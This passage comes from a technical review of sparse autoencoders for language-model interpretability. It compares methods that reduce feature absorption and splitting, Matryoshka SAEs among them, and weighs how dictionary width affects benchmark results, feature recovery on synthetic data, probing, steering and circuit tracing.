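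End-to-end training changes the reconstruction term of the loss. The language model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and the SAE is trained to minimise the difference between the resulting predictions and the original model's predictions. This could reduce some splitting, since separate latents for distinctions that don't affect the output no longer lower the loss. However, every training step must also run the rest of the language model, and an SAE might reproduce the predictions without reproducing the activations.

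End-to-end training does not remove the incentive for absorption. In the toy proof, absorption does not change the reconstruction, so it does not change the model's output either, and any remaining sparsity rule still favours absorption.

Martin-Linares and Ling estimate how much each latent in a Matryoshka SAE contributes to next-token prediction (its attribution) and carry the most important latents over into new rounds of training. This can remove latents that are redundant or appear only by chance in one run. But a latent that contributes a lot may still have absorbed another feature. The latent for "short" had by far the largest effect on how Gemma spelled the word because it had absorbed the S direction.

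### Effects and prices compared

No alternative has clearly beaten Matryoshka SAEs on absorption in models large enough for the first-letter test, except in the Qwen3-8B comparison, where all the rates were tiny. On Gemma, OrtSAE and the consistency loss achieve more than half of the reduction that Matryoshka SAEs do, with little or no loss of accuracy. Masking is added to Matryoshka SAEs rather than used in their place.

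Only Tree SAEs and SASA have results at several widths, both on GPT-2 small, so it is unknown whether, on larger models, any of these methods slows the growth of absorption as the SAE widens. The table covers the methods with a measured effect on absorption or splitting.

| Method | Cost addressed | Measured effect | Price | Matryoshka at equal L0 and width? | Widths tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
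| OrtSAE | Absorption, composition | Absorption 53–65% below BatchTopK | 3–4% more reconstruction error; some dead latents | Yes | One (65,536) |
| C²R | Absorption, splitting | Absorption 66% below BatchTopK on Gemma; splitting unclear | Little at the chosen weight | Yes | One (65,536) |
| Masking | Absorption | Lower at low L0; higher at L0 of 80 and 160 on Gemma | About one point of variance explained at low L0 | Yes, as an addition to it | One (4,096) |
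| Tied weights | Absorption | Removed in toy experiments | Reconstruction error when features overlap | No | Toy only |
| Tree SAE | Absorption, splitting | About equal to Matryoshka; better at 6,144 latents | More dead latents | Yes | Three |
| Matching pursuit | Missed hierarchy | More absorption and splitting than TopK | Lower interpretability; best reconstruction | Equal width, L0 varies by input | One (24,576) |
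| SASA | Splitting, absorption | Family absorption about half of Matryoshka's | Three to four times the loss in predictions; lower interpretability | Yes, counting single directions | Several |

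## Whether the costs of width outweigh the reconstruction gains

Results for most methods that limit splitting and absorption cover only one width, so they do not show whether a wide SAE is better overall than a narrow one. Lower reconstruction error matters mainly if the latents also become more useful for finding, detecting or changing concepts.

### Three widths on the same tests

In SAEBench, the largest controlled comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six sparsity levels at each width. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in total. Two of SAEBench's eight tests measure how cleanly the latents separate concepts.

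In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers set the latents for an unwanted property, such as gender, to zero and measure what share of a biased classifier's lost accuracy this restores. Suppose this raises a biased profession classifier's accuracy on balanced texts from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 95%. Zeroing the latents has restored 14 of the 35 lost percentage points, so the score is 0.40.

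In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they do the same to the latents for one class, such as dentists. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the other classes.

The table shows what happened on Gemma as width increased. The last column covers the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents.

| Test | Six other designs, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Matryoshka, same widths | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to a million latents |
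|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Generally better | Generally better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Generally better | Generally better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse |
| SCR | Worse in most | Generally better | Worse |

TPP also got worse with width in Gemma Scope. Karvonen and colleagues plot these trends but don't give the numbers for each width. Shi and colleagues put the highest average absorption rate in an earlier survey of SAEs at about 0.35.

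The rise in automated interpretability scores is weaker evidence for width than it seems, because the test favours narrow latents and hardly penalises absorption. A language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts, ten of them random, will activate it. A latent that fires only on "short" is easy to describe, even if it has absorbed the "starts with S" direction. A "starts with S" latent that misses a few words would also score well, because those words would rarely appear among the 14 texts.

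*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also compares designs at the same three widths, averaging results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure as they widened, while the other designs often got worse. This comparison is not independent confirmation, because it uses SAEBench's tests and, for the other designs, SAEBench's SAEs.

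A separate experiment in the same paper used meta-SAEs, which rebuild an SAE's decoder directions from shared parts. In dictionaries of 2,304 to 36,864 latents, the share of variance these parts explained rose with width for BatchTopK SAEs but stayed about the same for Matryoshka SAEs. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE it decomposed, so it also grew with width. This growth cannot explain the whole rise, because the meta-SAEs for Matryoshka SAEs grew too, without explaining more of the variance.

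Nesting worsens reconstruction only modestly compared with how much widening improves it. On Gemma, nesting raised the reconstruction error by about 7%. The scaling law for GPT-4 predicts that doubling the width from 65,536 latents, with 50 active, lowers the error by about 6%. If Gemma behaves similarly, one doubling of width would roughly offset the error that nesting adds. Nesting also cuts absorption by about 90%.

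### Whether width itself causes the decline

SAEBench trained all its SAEs on 500 million tokens, so the widest were probably the furthest from convergence. Their advantage in reconstruction is more convincing because they had it despite being less fully trained. Some of their disadvantages might also disappear with more training, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that larger training budgets may be worthwhile for wide dictionaries.

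The SCR test also sets a fixed number of latents to zero, 20 in the main results. That is 0.5% of a dictionary of 4,096 latents but only 0.03% of one of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents again, zeroing from 5 to 500 latents, and most designs still did worse at the larger width. This does not fully account for the difference in proportion, because each comparison zeroed the same number of latents at both widths. A proportional comparison would zero 20 latents in the narrower SAE and 80 in the wider one.

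They suggest that splitting or absorption causes the decline in SCR. In their plots, however, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty improved on SCR between these two widths, as did Matryoshka SAEs. The ReLU SAEs had the lowest SCR scores and the most absorption of any design, so more absorption does not always mean that SCR gets worse with width.

Dead latents can hide the absorption that comes with greater width. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb less than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. They attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents, which fits the theory, since a latent that never fires cannot absorb anything. Two SAEs of the same nominal width may therefore differ in absorption only because one has fewer live latents.

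The Matryoshka advantage also depends on the model and the dictionary width. It did not appear in SCR on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups only weakly. On Gemma it was clearest at 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues say it may shrink or vanish in narrower dictionaries.

### How reliable the tests are

More seriously, SCR and TPP may not measure quality at all. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated SAEBench's tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

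| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents set to zero | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With 50 latents, two TPP scores would have to differ by almost as much as the average score before the difference could be distinguished from noise. But noise alone probably does not explain the width results, because they are averaged over several sparsity levels and go in the same direction in most designs.

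Chanin also measured SCR and TPP during training. With 500 latents set to zero, both fell as training went on, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than finished ones. With ten latents set to zero, SCR fell in two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.033 and 0.065 per billion tokens. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were set to zero. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test.

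Given these results, undertraining is unlikely to explain the poor SCR scores of wide SAEs, since less training tends to raise the score. But the same results make a lower SCR score weak evidence of harm. The case against width therefore depends more on absorption. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric because it measures one specific failure, not general quality.

### Width and recovery when the features are known

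Artificial data avoids these proxies because researchers can compare each latent with the true features. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each input as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each of the 16,384 features, with some correlation between them, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. Common features have lower thresholds.
2. Give each active feature a random strength.
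3. Switch off any child whose parent is off, keep at most one child of each parent, and scale its strength with the parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add the results, together with a fixed bias.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for 10,880 features in all. The other 5,504 features are outside the hierarchy. On average, 34 features are active at once.

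Two scores measure recovery. The first is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features, paired one to one. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each value. A design's rank on reconstruction did not predict its rank on recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs did best on reconstruction but poorly on recovery, and Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern.

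The most informative experiment varied the number of dimensions in the space from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAE designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their latents matched the true features less well. They had apparently learned to exploit chance overlaps between features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input better while capturing the true features less accurately, even when every feature is a single direction.

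All of SynthSAEBench's SAEs have 4,096 latents, so it does not test width directly. Plascencia varied width on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. All of Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so the comparison shows how width affects feature recovery when reconstruction has little room to improve. A feature counted as matched if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

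| | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Median similarity of the closest latent | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Features with a latent at 0.90 or above | 15 | 34 |
| Runs with a split feature | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Doubling the width helped more than any change Plascencia made to the hierarchy. Extra random directions alone would have raised the median similarity by only about 0.03. Doubling the width also produced the only splits in these experiments. The gain was about nine matched features out of 256, so even the wider SAEs were very poor.

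These SAEs used full-batch training, which is unusual in practice. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more with ordinary batches, covering every planned combination of width, penalty and hierarchy. None recovered all the features, and the best setting, again with 512 latents, matched 4.6% of them.

### Finding rare concepts

The case for width is strongest when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. The wider SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for rarer concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling consider this kind of discovery, which needs no labelled data, SAEs' clearest advantage over other methods.

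In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*) found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences. It often fired on sentences that a standard test set labels as grammatical, and many of these were ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. Where the labels were wrong, the latent was more accurate than a probe trained on those labels. But an ordinary probe had also flagged mislabelled sentences, so the discovery did not require the SAE.

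How much a wider dictionary adds to discovery depends on how many of the added latents are both live and new, rather than reworked versions of old ones. For an illustrative estimate of one doubling, the share that are live comes from the TopK SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The share that are new comes from SAEs on GPT-2 small, where about 35% of the latents in the larger dictionary were new. Since the larger dictionary has twice as many latents as the smaller one, this is about 70% of the added latents. The other 30% or so are reworked versions of old ones.

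| Activations and L0 | Latents added (32,768 to 65,536) | Additional live latents | New latents | New per latent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 128 | 32,768 | 32,500 | 22,800 | 0.69 |
| Attention output, 128 | 32,768 | 16,800 | 11,800 | 0.36 |
| Residual stream, 32 | 32,768 | 7,500 | 5,300 | 0.16 |
| Attention output, 32 | 32,768 | 1,800 | 1,300 | 0.04 |

The inputs come from different SAEs on different models, so only the rough proportions are meaningful. In this budget, dead latents account for nearly all the difference between a productive doubling of width and a wasteful one. Methods that keep latents alive could therefore make widening an SAE much more useful for discovering features.

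The figures are also probably too high. Even two GPT-2 SAEs of equal width did not match on 6% of their latents, and subtracting that share would lower every figure in the last column by about a sixth. A new latent may also represent a combination of concepts, or none.

### Detecting a known concept

When a concept has labelled examples, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations instead of using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

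One study tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test result. Adding them also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

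SAE probes can look better when they are compared with a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined each latent's activations across all the tokens in a text, SAE probes beat standard probes that used only the last token in 19.6% of tasks. When the standard probes also combined information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Width made little difference to SAE probes, while a higher L0 improved them. Leask and colleagues tested single latents on eight datasets in GPT-2 small and found a complex relationship between width and accuracy that varied by dataset. Karvonen and colleagues also found only small differences between widths, although single latents did much better than single dimensions of the residual stream. These results concern fairly common concepts such as language, sentiment and profession. A narrow SAE may have no latent at all for a rare concept, so width could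 still be decisive for rare concepts.

A latent from a wide SAE can also be narrower than the concept a researcher wants to detect. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. They did not look for a more general latent in a narrower SAE, so the example does not prove that width caused the failure.

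Missing or curved features cannot be the whole reason that SAEs trail probes. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a linear direction, yet even the best SAE did worse than linear probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this gap to the SAEs' design and training. If hedging accounts for some of the gap, a wider SAE might close part of it.

### Removing or steering a concept

Removing a concept requires finding every latent that carries it, which absorption makes harder. In the example of 1,000 S words, suppose again that each word-specific latent completely absorbs the S direction for its word. If the ten most common words have latents, removing the S direction everywhere requires setting 11 latents to zero, the general one and the ten specific ones. If the hundred most common words have latents, it requires setting 101 to zero. In that case, zeroing only the general latent and those for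 the 19 most common words removes the S direction from only about 78% of S words in running text.

This is an extreme case, but it agrees with the editing experiment on Gemma, where switching first-letter latents worked better in an SAE with 16,000 latents than in one with 65,000. That experiment is better evidence than SCR or TPP that width makes removal harder, because it measured the model's own answers. A Matryoshka SAE should avoid much of the problem by keeping the general latent active.

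Steering may tolerate width better because it strengthens or suppresses a concept without having to remove it completely. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important latents can be enough to alter a model's behaviour, even when many latents share the concept. In their RAVEL test, researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Scores generally rose with L0, and among SAEs with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored best at L0 values from 40 to 200. These results show the importance of sparsity and SAE design more than the importance of width.

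Karvonen and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biology by setting the relevant latents to large negative values, a strong form of steering. The results depended more on the layer than on width. In the deepest Gemma Scope layers they tested, the method barely worked at any width.

### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components through which a model computes part of its output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for the roles of latents in attention circuits by passing their decoder directions through the model's weights. A smaller share of latents met its criteria in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents than in one for Gemma 2 9B with 16,384. Width is one possible reason, because if the number of latents with a clear role stays the same, doubling the total halves their share.

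Splitting is another possible reason. If several narrow latents replace a broad one and each carries only part of its direction, each has a proportionally lower attention score when examined alone. The comparison cannot establish either explanation, because the two SAEs come from different models.

Examining decoder directions alone may also exaggerate the effect, because it ignores how strongly each latent fires. In Gemma, for example, the latent for "short" had low similarity to the S direction but made up for it by firing strongly. An analysis that includes activation strength would find this latent, but it would still trace a different path for "short" than for most other S words, even if the model handles them all in the same way. For circuits, the drawback of width may therefore be that one general mechanism appears as many separate ones, though there is much less direct evidence for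 this than for the rise in absorption.
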